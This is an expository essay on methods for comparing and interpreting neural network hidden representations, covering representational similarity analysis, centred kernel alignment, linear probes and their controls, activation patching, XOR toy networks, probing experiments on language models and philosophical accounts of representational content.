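It is hard to compare two networks by pairing their hidden units and comparing each pair's activations. The networks may have different numbers of hidden units, and the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. A unit in one network may also have no counterpart in the other, because two networks can spread the same information over their units in different ways. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes a search by Wang and colleagues for groups of units in two networks whose activations could be calculated from each other as weighted sums. In intermediate layers, even the largest matching groups were very small.

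Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, compared networks using the distances between their hidden states. They ran the same inputs through two networks and, in each one, measured the distance between the hidden states for every pair of inputs. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of distances. With m inputs, each set contains m(m − 1)/2 distances, so the networks can have different numbers of hidden units. Shifting, rotating or reflecting a network's hidden states does not change the distances, and correlation ignores their overall scale.

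They preferred this to comparing cluster trees because they knew of no accepted way to measure how similar two trees are.

### Colour networks with different inputs and sizes

Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple, with one output unit for each colour. The data were measurements of light at wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres, which they encoded in four ways:

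| Encoding | Input units | What the units received |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | measurements at 12 wavelengths, scaled to between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | 96 | the same measurements as 8-digit binary numbers |
| Gaussian | 60 | each measurement spread over five units, with those nearest its value most active |
| Sequential | 3 | the digits of the sample's position in the list, 001 to 627 |

The sequential encoding contains no measurements, but the list was in order of colour, so a sample's position still says something about its category.

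Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden units for each encoding. Networks with the same encoding always correlated above 0.87. Networks with different encodings correlated above 0.8 among the first three encodings, and somewhat lower when one network used the sequential encoding. Laakso and Cottrell compared the encodings to the sense organs of different species, and concluded that species which categorise the world alike can also have similar internal structure.

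The correlations are weaker evidence for that than they appear, because the first three encodings were already similar. The distances between inputs correlated at nearly 1 between the real and Gaussian encodings, and at about 0.6 between the binary encoding and each of the other two.

In another experiment, they varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using the sequential encoding and a real encoding with all 61 measurements. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The others gave these average correlations:

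| Comparison | Real | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| Ten networks with 5 hidden units and different starting weights | 0.929 | 0.944 |
| Hidden states and their own inputs (3 to 10 units) | 0.232 | 0.333 |

The last row shows that the networks did not simply reproduce the arrangement of their inputs. However, networks with the real encoding correlated at only about 0.3 with those with the sequential one. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the likely reason. All these networks had the same five target outputs, so shared targets were not enough to produce strong agreement.

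Laakso and Cottrell published a longer version of the study in 2000. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, repeated all of its experiments and got similar results.

### What one correlation can hide

Townsend also trained networks to recognise people in photographs and calculated three correlations for each pair of networks. The first used the distances between all hidden states, as Laakso and Cottrell had done. The second used only the distances between the average states for each person, and the third used only the distances between states for photographs of the same person.

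| Photographs | Hidden units | All states | Averages for each person | Within each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 10 people | 80 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 80 of 10 people | 5 to 25 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 165 of 15 people | 80 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 165 of 15 people | 5 to 25 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The smaller networks agreed on which photographs showed the same person, as the task required, but not on which people were similar to each other.

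Grouping by person alone can produce a high overall correlation. The 80 photographs form 3,160 pairs, of which 280 show the same person twice. Suppose that photographs of different people are on average 1 unit farther apart than photographs of the same person, and that the distances in each network also vary randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The correlation between two such networks would be about 0.83, even though they share only the grouping by person. Some of the agreement among the colour networks may have the same cause, though Townsend found a consistent arrangement of the colours themselves in a wide range of colour networks.

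### Two XOR networks that barely correlate

The 1986 solutions to XOR with one hidden unit show the opposite problem, a low correlation between networks that compute the same function. In the hand-built solution, the hidden unit turns on only when both inputs are on. In an idealised version of the trained solution, it turns on only when both are off. The table gives the distances between the three-number points that each output unit receives as input.

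| Pair | AND solution | Neither-input solution |
|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 00 and 10 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 00 and 11 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 01 and 10 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 01 and 11 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 10 and 11 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

The two columns contain the same six numbers but correlate at only 0.14. The point far from the others is 11 in the AND solution and 00 in the neither-input solution.

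An output unit can compute the same functions from either set of points. If a is the activation of the AND unit, the activation of the neither-input unit is 1 − x₁ − x₂ + a for all four inputs. Any weighted sum of the values in one network is therefore a weighted sum of the values in the other, plus a constant. The correlation is low because the distances between the points differ, even though a hyperplane can separate the same groups of inputs in both networks.

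The mismatch arises because XOR's symmetry makes these solutions mirror images. Swapping 0 and 1 in the labels of one network's points would raise the correlation to 1. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) prove in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* that such symmetries can make equally good networks look different.

Their simplest example encodes compass directions with four ReLU units, each of which responds most strongly to one direction. If the units' preferred directions are north, east, south and west, each of those inputs activates a single unit, so the states for north and east have a similarity of 0. Similarity here is the product of each unit's activations in the two states, summed over the units. If we turn the preferred directions by 45 degrees, north and east each activate two units, one of which they share, and their similarity rises to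 0.5. The network still encodes every direction equally well. The result applies only to tasks that have the symmetry, so turning the units could matter if north had a special meaning for the task.

The two recodings with two hidden units, which merge opposite pairs of inputs, differ even more. With threshold units, their distances correlate at −0.79.

### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists face the same matching problem when they compare a network with a brain, because a measurement from a brain scanner has no counterpart among the network's units. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini addressed it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). Their method, usually abbreviated to RSA, is a more general form of Laakso and Cottrell's:

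RSA(X, Y) = correlation between d(xᵢ, xⱼ) and d(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs i < j

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the states that input i produces in the two systems, and d is a measure of distance. The analyst chooses both the distance and the type of correlation. Spearman's correlation is a common choice and compares only the ranking of the distances. For the two XOR solutions with one hidden unit, it gives 0.17 instead of 0.14.

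RSA doesn't take into account what each unit does, so it can compare a brain with a network. It also doesn't take into account what a network does with its hidden states afterwards. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that networks with the same hidden states get an RSA score of 1 even if they were trained for different tasks.

### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) to the study of deep networks. It also compares how each network arranges a set of inputs, but it uses products of activations instead of distances. In its usual, linear form:

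CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables of activations with one row for each input and one column for each unit. The analyst first subtracts each unit's mean activation from its column. YᵀX then has one entry for every pair of units, one from each network. Each entry is the product of the two units' activations, summed over all inputs. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1.

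For the two XOR solutions with one hidden unit, the numerator is 49/16 and the denominator is 57/16, so CKA is 0.86, compared with 0.14 for the correlation of distances. CKA uses each state's position relative to the centre of all four. In both networks, 00 and 11 lie on roughly opposite sides of that centre, and so do 01 and 10. CKA gives this similarity more weight than the difference in which point is farthest from the centre.

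However, Alex Williams points out in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that RSA and CKA are formally equivalent once RSA includes a suitable centring step. Here, centring accounts for much of the difference between the scores. The two-unit networks that merge opposite pairs get a CKA of only 0.20, so they are less alike than the first pair by both measures.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, looks for weighted sums of units in each network that correlate as strongly as possible. The three measures ignore different changes to the hidden states:

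| Change to one network's hidden states | RSA (Euclidean distance) | Linear CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder or rotate the axes | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Multiply every axis by ten | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Multiply one axis by ten | can change the score | can change the score | ignored |

CCA ignores changes that later weights can undo, such as the stretching of an axis. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure that ignores all such changes is useless when there are at least as many units as inputs, because it gives every pair of networks the same score. The XOR example comes close to this case, with four points in three dimensions. The points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, and stretching, skewing and shifting can turn any tetrahedron into any other. CCA would therefore rate the AND solution as identical to the neither-input solution and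 to four random points.

To compare the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of an image network from different starting weights. They used each measure to match every layer of one copy to the most similar layer of another, which should be the layer at the same depth. The matches were correct 99.3% of the time with CKA and 1.4% of the time with the worst-performing version of CCA. On Transformers, all the measures did reasonably well.

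### High scores from different features

The image-network test shows that CKA can identify corresponding layers, but two networks can get a high score while responding to different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) constructed such cases in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*.

They began with two simple systems, one that compares points by the distance between them and one that compares them by their direction from the origin. When the inputs formed clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the systems' similarity tables were highly correlated, because the clusters differ in both position and direction. When the same systems were given clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8), the correlation was low, because the centres were just as far apart but lay in the same direction.

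Dujmović and colleagues trained a network to sort photographs into ten categories and measured the distances between the categories in its last convolutional layer. They then added one coloured pixel to every photograph, in a position that depended on the category, and trained more networks on the altered photographs. These networks relied entirely on the pixel, with nearly perfect accuracy when it was present and close to chance when it was missing. The original network ignored it.

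In one version, the distances between pixel positions matched the distances between categories in the original network. A network that relied on these pixels had about as high an RSA score with the original network as two normally trained networks had with each other. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the category distances or when the photographs had no such pixel.

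They repeated this with recordings from macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. When the patches were small and suitably placed, networks that relied only on them matched the brain data as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did.

In both experiments, Dujmović and colleagues chose the positions using the target's own distances, and such a close match might be unlikely in real data. In their last experiment they therefore used only the hierarchy of the categories. They put the pixels for animate things near one another and away from those for inanimate things, and the pixels for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. The resulting networks matched human brain data as well as a normally trained network did. The score was significantly lower with random positions. In real photographs, shape, colour and texture may all follow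 the same hierarchy, so systems that rely on different features could still get high scores.

Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that this explains any published result. They recommend testing systems on more varied inputs, running experiments that separate the candidate features, and describing a high score as similar geometry only.

### The dispute over measures

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) responds to this criticism by arguing that RSA and CKA concern what a linear readout could extract, and were "never intended to assert mechanistic or circuit equivalence".

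But the measures can mislead even about readouts, as the XOR example shows. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) finds that parts of the hidden states irrelevant to the task can dominate an RSA score, making networks that compute the same function look arbitrarily different. It proposes removing those parts before comparing the networks. RSA scores are then higher when a regression predicts one network's states from the other's more accurately.

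*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports that, on a large collection of photographs, similarity scores between the hidden states of two networks were higher on several measures for images on which the networks' answers disagreed than for images on which they agreed. Lampinen and colleagues found that the difficulty of the features also biases RSA. They trained small networks to output two features each. Easy features affect the distances between hidden states more than hard ones, so the scores did not simply reflect how many features two networks had in common.

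CKA has a further problem when there are few inputs. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that it can then report similarity that does not exist. If two networks have p units each and all their activations are independent random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, CKA on n inputs is about p/(p + n). For 300 units:

| Inputs | CKA between unrelated random states |
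|---|---|
| 30 | 0.91 |
| 300 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 0.09 |

With few inputs, the random states are all nearly the same distance apart, and CKA counts this as agreement. Correlating the distances gives about 0 on average, because correlation subtracts the mean distance. Corrected versions of CKA largely remove this bias.

The choice of measure matters more in some studies than in others. *Contravariance Theory* cites a 2024 comparison in which RSA and CKA scores correlated at 0.64 across a collection of models. In a study of how people perceive scenes, *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), the two scores correlated at 0.91 across brain regions and led to the same main conclusion. Williams counts well over 30 measures in use and recommends reporting several.

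The choice of inputs may matter more. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared 27 representations of speech in 15 languages, including trained networks and simple sound spectra. They used an independent standard for comparison, the distances between vowels calculated from the resonances of the vocal tract. The trained networks' RSA scores against this standard were 0.0545 higher than those of the spectra. Choosing a different set of vowels, without changing their number, changed that gap by 0.146 on average. Increasing the number of vowels from five to 28 changed it by only 0.005. The ranking of the models was stable across these choices, but the ranking of the languages was not.

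### What a second network adds

If networks with different starting weights develop a common structure, that structure is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Finding its source requires varying other things too, as Laakso and Cottrell did with the input encoding and the number of hidden units. Architecture can also affect the structure. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), researchers used CKA to compare recurrent networks trained on the same task, and the networks fell into groups by architecture.

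Differences between networks that learn the same task also show which properties the task does not require. The hand-built XOR network detects the input 11, but the network trained in 1986 solves the problem without doing so. The six ReLU networks that Theiss and colleagues trained on XOR fell into two families with nearly unrelated similarity tables, so a property that appears in only one family cannot be necessary for the task.

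For larger networks, it helps to compare the distances within categories separately from those between categories, and to repeat the comparison with inputs that separate features that usually occur together. By removing one pixel from each photograph, Dujmović and colleagues showed that two networks with almost the same distances had learned to recognise different things.

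## Is the structure learned, and does the network use it?

Structure in hidden states can support three separate claims about a property of the input. The property is readable if a linear probe, a linear classifier that the analyst trains on the hidden states, can predict it. It is learned if training the network put it there. It is used if the network's output depends on it. A property such as XOR can easily be readable without being learned or used.

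### Reading XOR from random weights

A linear probe on three hidden units has four parameters, three weights and a bias. XOR has four possible inputs, so fitting the probe means solving four equations with four unknowns. Unless the four hidden states lie in one plane, a solution exists for any target values, so the probe can read XOR and the other 15 functions of two binary inputs equally well.

Logistic units with random weights almost always meet this condition. If the weights and biases come from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, the probability that all four states fall in one plane is zero. Suppose a random draw, rounded to whole numbers, gives unit 1 weights of 2 and 3 and a bias of −1; unit 2 weights of −3 and 1 and a bias of 1; and unit 3 weights of 1 and −2 and a bias of −1.

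| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | h₁ + h₂ + 2h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1.54 |
| 01 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.047 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 1.85 |
| 11 | 0.982 | 0.269 | 0.119 | 1.49 |

The last column gives the output of a probe with weights of 1, 1 and 2, and a threshold of 1.7 classifies all four inputs correctly. No two of these units would be enough, because for each pair, the segment from 00 to 11 crosses the segment from 01 to 10.

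This network is untrained, so it has not learned XOR. It also doesn't have to use XOR to produce its output. If the output unit has a weight of 1 from unit 1, weights of 0 from the other two and a threshold of 0.5, the network computes OR. Copying the activations of units 2 and 3 from the run on 11 into the run on 01 lowers the probe's sum to 1.39, so the probe's output changes to 0, but the network's output stays at 1 because it depends only on unit 1.

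The guarantee does not cover how far the states are from a common plane. When the random weights are small, logistic units are nearly linear and the four states are almost coplanar, so a little noise can hide XOR from the probe. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) describes another limit of random weights. They let a linear readout make more classifications, but they can also pull similar inputs apart, so the readout may generalise poorly to new inputs.

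### Controls for what training added

The simplest control is to run the same analysis on the raw inputs. Rosenberg did this with his spelling table, and Chater and Conkey with their word counts, and in both cases much of the structure found in the hidden states was also in the inputs. This control is not enough for XOR, because even a random hidden layer lets a linear probe read XOR, which it cannot do from the two raw inputs.

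To check whether training produced the structure, the analyst repeats the analysis on an untrained baseline, networks with the same architecture and random weights, and credits training only with the difference. In the experiment that paired an easy feature with the parity of four inputs, Lampinen and colleagues found that a probe could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. High accuracy for that feature after training is therefore not evidence that the network learned it.

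A third control tests the probe by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For a probe that reads parts of speech, the analyst gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and labels every occurrence of the word with it (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025). A probe can do well on these labels only by memorising words. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective on this task than small multilayer networks with similar accuracy. Bullinaria's random-group test follows the same principle.

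Selectivity does not always distinguish a network that computes XOR from a random one. In the random network above, a probe fits all 16 possible labellings of the four inputs, so its selectivity for XOR is 0. In the two-unit OR/AND network, 01 and 10 share a hidden state, so a probe must get one of them wrong whenever their labels differ. Its accuracy is 100% on XOR but averages 87.5% over the 16 labellings, which gives a selectivity of 12.5 points. The hand-built network with one hidden unit and direct connections also computes XOR, but its selectivity is 0. The four points that its output unit receives do not lie in one plane, so a probe can fit every labelling, as it can in the random network.

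*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but objects to the design of Hewitt and Liang's control task. In real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best model for the control task therefore memorises the vocabulary and guesses the most common label for unfamiliar words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. But an untrained network could encode it too, so the analyst needs to test one as well as run the control task.

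### Distances before and after learning categories

Measuring the same network before and after a particular kind of training gives a more specific baseline. Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991) did this in *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets* to model categorical perception. People and animals perceive a difference within a category as smaller than an equal difference across its boundary. Two shades of yellow, for example, look more alike than a yellow and a green whose wavelengths are just as far apart.

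The inputs were eight lines of different lengths, coded on eight input units. Harnad and his co-authors first trained networks to reproduce their input and measured the distance between the hidden states for each pair of lines. They then trained the networks to name lines 1 to 4 "short" and lines 5 to 8 "long" while still reproducing the input, and measured the distances again.

The experiment used six input codes. In a "place" code, line 4 is 00010000, and all pairs of lines are equally far apart. In a "thermometer" code, line 4 is 11110000, and the more two lines differ in length, the farther apart they are. Before category training, the distances between hidden states followed the same patterns, so this part of the structure came from the inputs.

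For all six codes, category training then shrank the distances within each category and stretched those between categories, almost without exception. The change was already present when the networks first separated the categories. It also occurred with 12 hidden units, so squeezing eight inputs into a smaller layer did not cause it. With some codes, lines left out of the category training moved in the same way.

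Harnad and colleagues also compared networks that had learned both tasks with separate networks that had only learned to reproduce their inputs. The effect was much smaller and did not appear with every code, so some of it may depend on the order of training. The task was also easier than XOR, because a hyperplane can already separate short from long lines in the input space.

### XORs in language models

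In the January 2024 post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Samuel Marks described an experiment with statements about the locations of cities. Half of the statements contained the word "not", and Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Marks then trained linear probes on the hidden states of LLaMA-2-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, at the final full stop of each statement. The probes could detect whether a statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". Surprisingly, they could also detect the XOR of these two features, with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on statements outside the training set.

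The model has no obvious use for this XOR. With only the two separate features, a probe can answer yes whenever "Alice" or "not" is present, which is right for three of the four combinations. That gives an accuracy of 75%, so the separate features do not explain the result.

Random recoding could have made the XOR readable, since the hidden states have 5,120 dimensions and the two features have only four combinations. Marks tested this by shuffling the numbers within each of the model's weight tables, which keeps the general statistics of the weights but destroys what the model learned. Probes could still read "Alice" and "not", but the XOR probe no longer beat 75%, so the trained weights matter. This result is compatible with the geometry of four points, because a shuffled network may move the four group averages only slightly out of a plane, and the variation between cities can hide that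 shift.

Marks and the commenters on the post offered several explanations:

- The model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with some combination of "Alice" and "not", and a probe can add up these weak signals. Marks thought this the most likely explanation.
- The parts of the model that process one feature work slightly differently when the other is present. Any systematic difference is enough for a probe.
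- XOR with "not" may be useful after all, because "not" reverses whether a statement is true.
- Early layers may compute many combinations of features in case later layers need them.

The XOR is a by-product in the first two explanations and has at least a potential use in the others. Probe accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish between them.

The result also raises a problem for probes in general. Suppose an analyst trains a probe to read feature *a* only on examples where feature *b* is absent. In those examples, *a* and *a* XOR *b* have the same value, so if both are equally strong in the hidden states, the probe weights them equally. When *b* is present, the two have opposite values and cancel out, so the probe does no better than chance.

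Probes often work on kinds of statements they weren't trained on. Marks trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones using only statements that began with "Alice:", and it also worked on statements that began with "Bob:". A probe trained on statements without "not" worked less well on statements with it. Marks's plots suggest that the successes occurred because single features were stronger than their XORs. "Not" and "Alice" appeared in the first and third principal components of the hidden states, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

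Attempts to repeat the finding had mixed results. One commenter used product reviews and a different model, and got over 90% accuracy on the separate features but no more than 75% on their XOR. Others found that XOR accuracy in Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studied a toy network from which a linear readout could recover both a single feature and an XOR, but the weights for the XOR were about 2.4 times as large overall. Analysts usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, which favours the single feature and may explain why probes generalise as well as they do.

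### XOR decoding in the brain

Neuroscientists use XOR to study the dimensionality of neural activity. Each experimental condition gives a point whose coordinates are the firing rates of the recorded neurons. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) considers four conditions that combine two binary variables. If the points form a flat square, a linear decoder can read each variable but not their XOR. If the square is bent far enough out of its plane, the decoder can read the XOR too.

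XOR decoding alone does not prove high dimensionality, since the OR/AND network makes XOR readable in two dimensions. Bernardi and colleagues therefore use shattering dimensionality, the decoder's average accuracy over every way of dividing the conditions into two equal groups. Four conditions have three such divisions, and eight have 35.

Another test is whether a decoder trained under some conditions works under others. When points are placed at random, a decoder can read every division of them, but it performs at chance under new conditions. Activity recorded in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of monkeys did well in both readability and generalization, as did simulated networks.

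*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) shows how this activity changes with learning. Two macaques saw a blue or green stimulus followed by a square or a diamond, and the XOR of colour and shape determined whether they got a reward. The researchers recorded 376 neurons in total, starting with the animals' first session, and divided the sessions into four stages.

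| Property | Decoding accuracy from stage 1 to stage 4 |
|---|---|
| Colour | fell |
| Shape | fell |
| Width of the shape (irrelevant to the reward) | fell |
| XOR of colour and shape | no significant change |
| Average over all 35 divisions | fell |

The XOR was already readable in the first stage, when neurons responded to random-looking mixtures of colour, shape and their XOR. An analyst who had recorded only the last stage might have wrongly concluded that learning made it readable. Learning removed much of the information about other properties from the activity. It also made an XOR decoder trained on trials with one value of a feature more accurate on trials with the other value. Wójcik and colleagues caution that this improvement could reflect the expected reward or preparation to move, both of which vary with the XOR in this task.

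### Testing use by changing hidden states

To show that the output depends on a property, the analyst has to change the hidden states and observe the output, because decoding and baselines cannot show this. One method removes a unit by fixing its activation at 0 or at its average. Activation patching, another method, replaces a hidden state with the state that another input produced.

The trained XOR network of 1986, with one hidden unit and direct connections, can illustrate both. Its hidden unit has an activation of 0.900 for the input 00 and nearly 0 for the other three inputs. Below, the middle column of results shows the outputs when the activation is fixed at 0 for every input, and the last column shows them when it is fixed at 0.900.

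| Input | Normal output | Hidden unit removed | Hidden activation copied from 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 01 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Removing the hidden unit changes only the answer for 00, so the network computes NAND instead of XOR. An analyst who tested removal only on the other three inputs would conclude that the unit does nothing. Copying the unit's activation from 00 into the runs for 01 and 10 turns the output off for those inputs too.

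Both interventions have limits. Removing a unit may have no effect because other units do the same job, as in Bullinaria's larger networks. Patching can create combinations of activations that never occur when the network runs normally. In the XOR network, for example, no input turns on both the second input unit and the hidden unit. A patch that turns on both shows how the output unit would respond to that combination, but not what it does in normal operation.

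### Moving an answer between two runs of a language model

Language models often do better when they write out intermediate steps before answering. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used patching to test whether the hidden states behind those steps can produce the answer on their own. They studied LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks, including arithmetic, logic and common-sense questions.

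For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas ran the model twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once asking for only the answer. They copied hidden states from the first run, one at a time, into the same layer at the end of the second prompt. On average, 17% of the states in LLaMA and 28% in Qwen made the model answer correctly. They call these states "recovering" and the others "failed". A linear probe could partly tell the two kinds apart on new questions. Given one state of each kind, it ranked the recovering state higher 84% of the time for LLaMA and 80% for Qwen, where chance is 50%.

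For each question, they then averaged the recovering states and the failed states separately, and subtracted half the failed average from the recovering one. Before the model began a direct answer, they rotated its last hidden state to point in the resulting direction, without changing the state's length.

| Condition | LLaMA accuracy | Qwen accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no change | 46% | 52% |
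| Step-by-step reasoning, no change | 69% | 77% |
| Rotated to the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Rotated to the average failed state | 9% | 16% |
| Rotated to the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

A single hidden state can therefore strongly affect the answer. The states that failed came from the same chains of reasoning, so the benefit depends on which states the researchers chose as well as on their source. Averaging the directions over a task removed the benefit, which means the effective direction differs between questions.

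Choosing the recovering states required knowing the correct answers, so the 85% does not measure how well the model could do by itself. In a yes-or-no task, some of these states may simply push the model towards the correct word. That could explain why, on a task about judging causes, the probe for Qwen was close to chance, at 52%, but the rotation raised accuracy from 56% to 86%. If recovering states push towards "yes" on some questions and "no" on others, they may have nothing in common that a probe could use across questions.

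The intervention also shows only what a state does in the direct run. In the original run, later reasoning steps may override it, and some of the recovering states came from chains that ended in a wrong answer.

### Strong features and important features

Interventions can also show whether a property that barely affects the distances between hidden states still matters to the output. Lampinen and colleagues tested this on a network in which the easy feature explained far more of the variance than parity did. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the average hidden states with and without it, then shifted the hidden states by positive and negative multiples of that difference.

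Shifting the states along the easy feature's direction flipped the network's answer for that feature on every test input and left all its parity answers unchanged. Shifting them along the parity direction did the reverse, except when the shift was extremely large. The network therefore used both features, and each output depended on its own direction. Flipping the parity answers took a smaller shift because the states for odd and even inputs were closer together.

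The variance of the easy feature also kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while parity was improving fastest. So the amount of variance is a poor guide even to what a network is currently learning. The bias is also not always towards the easiest feature. Convolutional image networks were biased towards colour, which they learned fastest, but a version with connections that skip layers was biased towards shape, which it learned most slowly.

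The imbalance can affect any model later trained on the hidden states. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on these states to predict a label that the easy feature and parity predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy feature. Sparse autoencoders may have a similar bias, because missing a low-variance feature adds little to the error they are trained to reduce.

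## Do clusters and regions of hidden states represent anything?

Changing a hidden state can show that a network's output depends on it, but this doesn't settle whether the state also means something, as a dot on a map stands for a town. Philosophers who think it does still disagree about which item carries the meaning. That item is called the vehicle of content, and the content is what it means. *What the hell is a representation anyway* explains this distinction for readers who work on AI. In a brain, the vehicle might be the firing rate of certain neurons and the content might be the presence of a predator. In an artificial network, the vehicle might be a single unit, a point in activation space, a cluster, a region or the whole set of hidden states.

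Representation requires more than correlation. In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea defines correlational information as the information one event carries about another when the first changes the probability of the second. Such information is everywhere, including in untrained networks. A representation also has conditions under which it is correct, so it can be wrong, as a map is when it puts a town in the wrong place.

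### Meaning from relative position

In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) rejects the simplest view, that each hidden unit stands for one property and a hidden state means a mixture of these properties in proportion to the activations. Shea calls this the microfeatural assumption. It would give meanings even to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, because every unit in such a network responds to some odd assortment of inputs.

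Paul Churchland's early "state space semantics" also tied meaning to the axes of activation space. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019) illustrate his 1989 view in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, where a concept is a partition of the space and its prototype lies at the centre. In 1998 Churchland dropped the link to the axes and held that a point gets its content from its position relative to the other meaningful points and from its causal links to the environment. The average hidden state for each category is that category's prototype. The distances between prototypes reflect how similar the categories are, and a state far from its prototype stands for an unusual member.

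Churchland was responding to Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who argued that two people can share a thought although their brains differ, so a theory of content has to explain how states of different networks can have the same content. If each hidden unit is a dimension of meaning, an extra unit adds a dimension, so networks with different numbers of hidden units could never have states with the same content. In their example, "wet and potable" differs in content from "wet and potable and H2O".

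Laakso and Cottrell's comparison of distances seemed to answer this, because it works between networks of different sizes and doesn't require matching their axes. Churchland adopted it as a measure of similarity of content. Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that similar distances do not guarantee similar contents, and that similarity of content makes no sense unless contents can also be identical. Shea agrees that identical content must be possible but denies that this undermines Churchland's view, because identical content would be a perfect match of distances, which is possible even if it almost never happens.

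XOR supports the other part of their reply. The distances between points in the two solutions with one hidden unit match perfectly once we swap 0 and 1 in one network's labels, but the point for 11 in one network then matches the point for 00 in the other. Relative position therefore cannot settle which input a point represents, so Churchland's causal links to the environment have to settle it.

### Content for clusters

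Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, argues for being explicit about which items carry content. His candidates are clusters of hidden states. The thesis of 2003 gives the rule in full. The analyst clusters the states of the training inputs that the network classifies correctly, then looks for a property that meets three conditions:

- all the inputs in the cluster share it
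- it distinguishes them from the inputs in other clusters
- it is relevant, causally or by definition, to the properties that the outputs stand for

When an input activates a cluster, the network represents that input as having the property that cluster stands for. In NETtalk, one cluster would mean "vowel" and another "consonant". If a new input lands in the vowel cluster without being a vowel, the network has misrepresented it. The people who train the network give the outputs their meanings, and the hidden clusters get theirs from the outputs.

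On this theory, two networks can share a content even if they arrange their clusters differently, because a cluster's content doesn't depend on its position relative to other clusters. Shea therefore treats a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test as sufficient for shared content but not necessary, and he applies the test only to networks that give the same answers to the same samples. Even then, a high score may not guarantee shared content. In the pixel experiments of Dujmović and colleagues, networks that had learned from different photographs could match on distances while relying on different features.

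The rule is hard to apply to words like "give". Bullinaria's reading network pronounced "give" correctly but put it in a cluster with "gibe", "five" and "fife". If the cluster means "long i", the network misrepresents "give". Shea allows for correct outputs despite misrepresentation but treats them as lucky accidents, whereas Bullinaria's network handled its exceptions reliably. If the cluster instead means "i, then a consonant, then e", the network does not misrepresent "give", but the cluster no longer explains how the network pronounces the word.

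### Content for decision regions

In *Polytopes as vehicles of informational content in feedforward neural networks*, Azhar (2014) treats decision regions as the carriers of a network's informational content. Wiles and Ollila had already noted in 1992 that regions of hidden unit space can be identified with classes of equivalent outputs, and Azhar added a way to measure what each region means. His polytopes differ from those in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), whose boundaries come from the hidden units' own nonlinearities.

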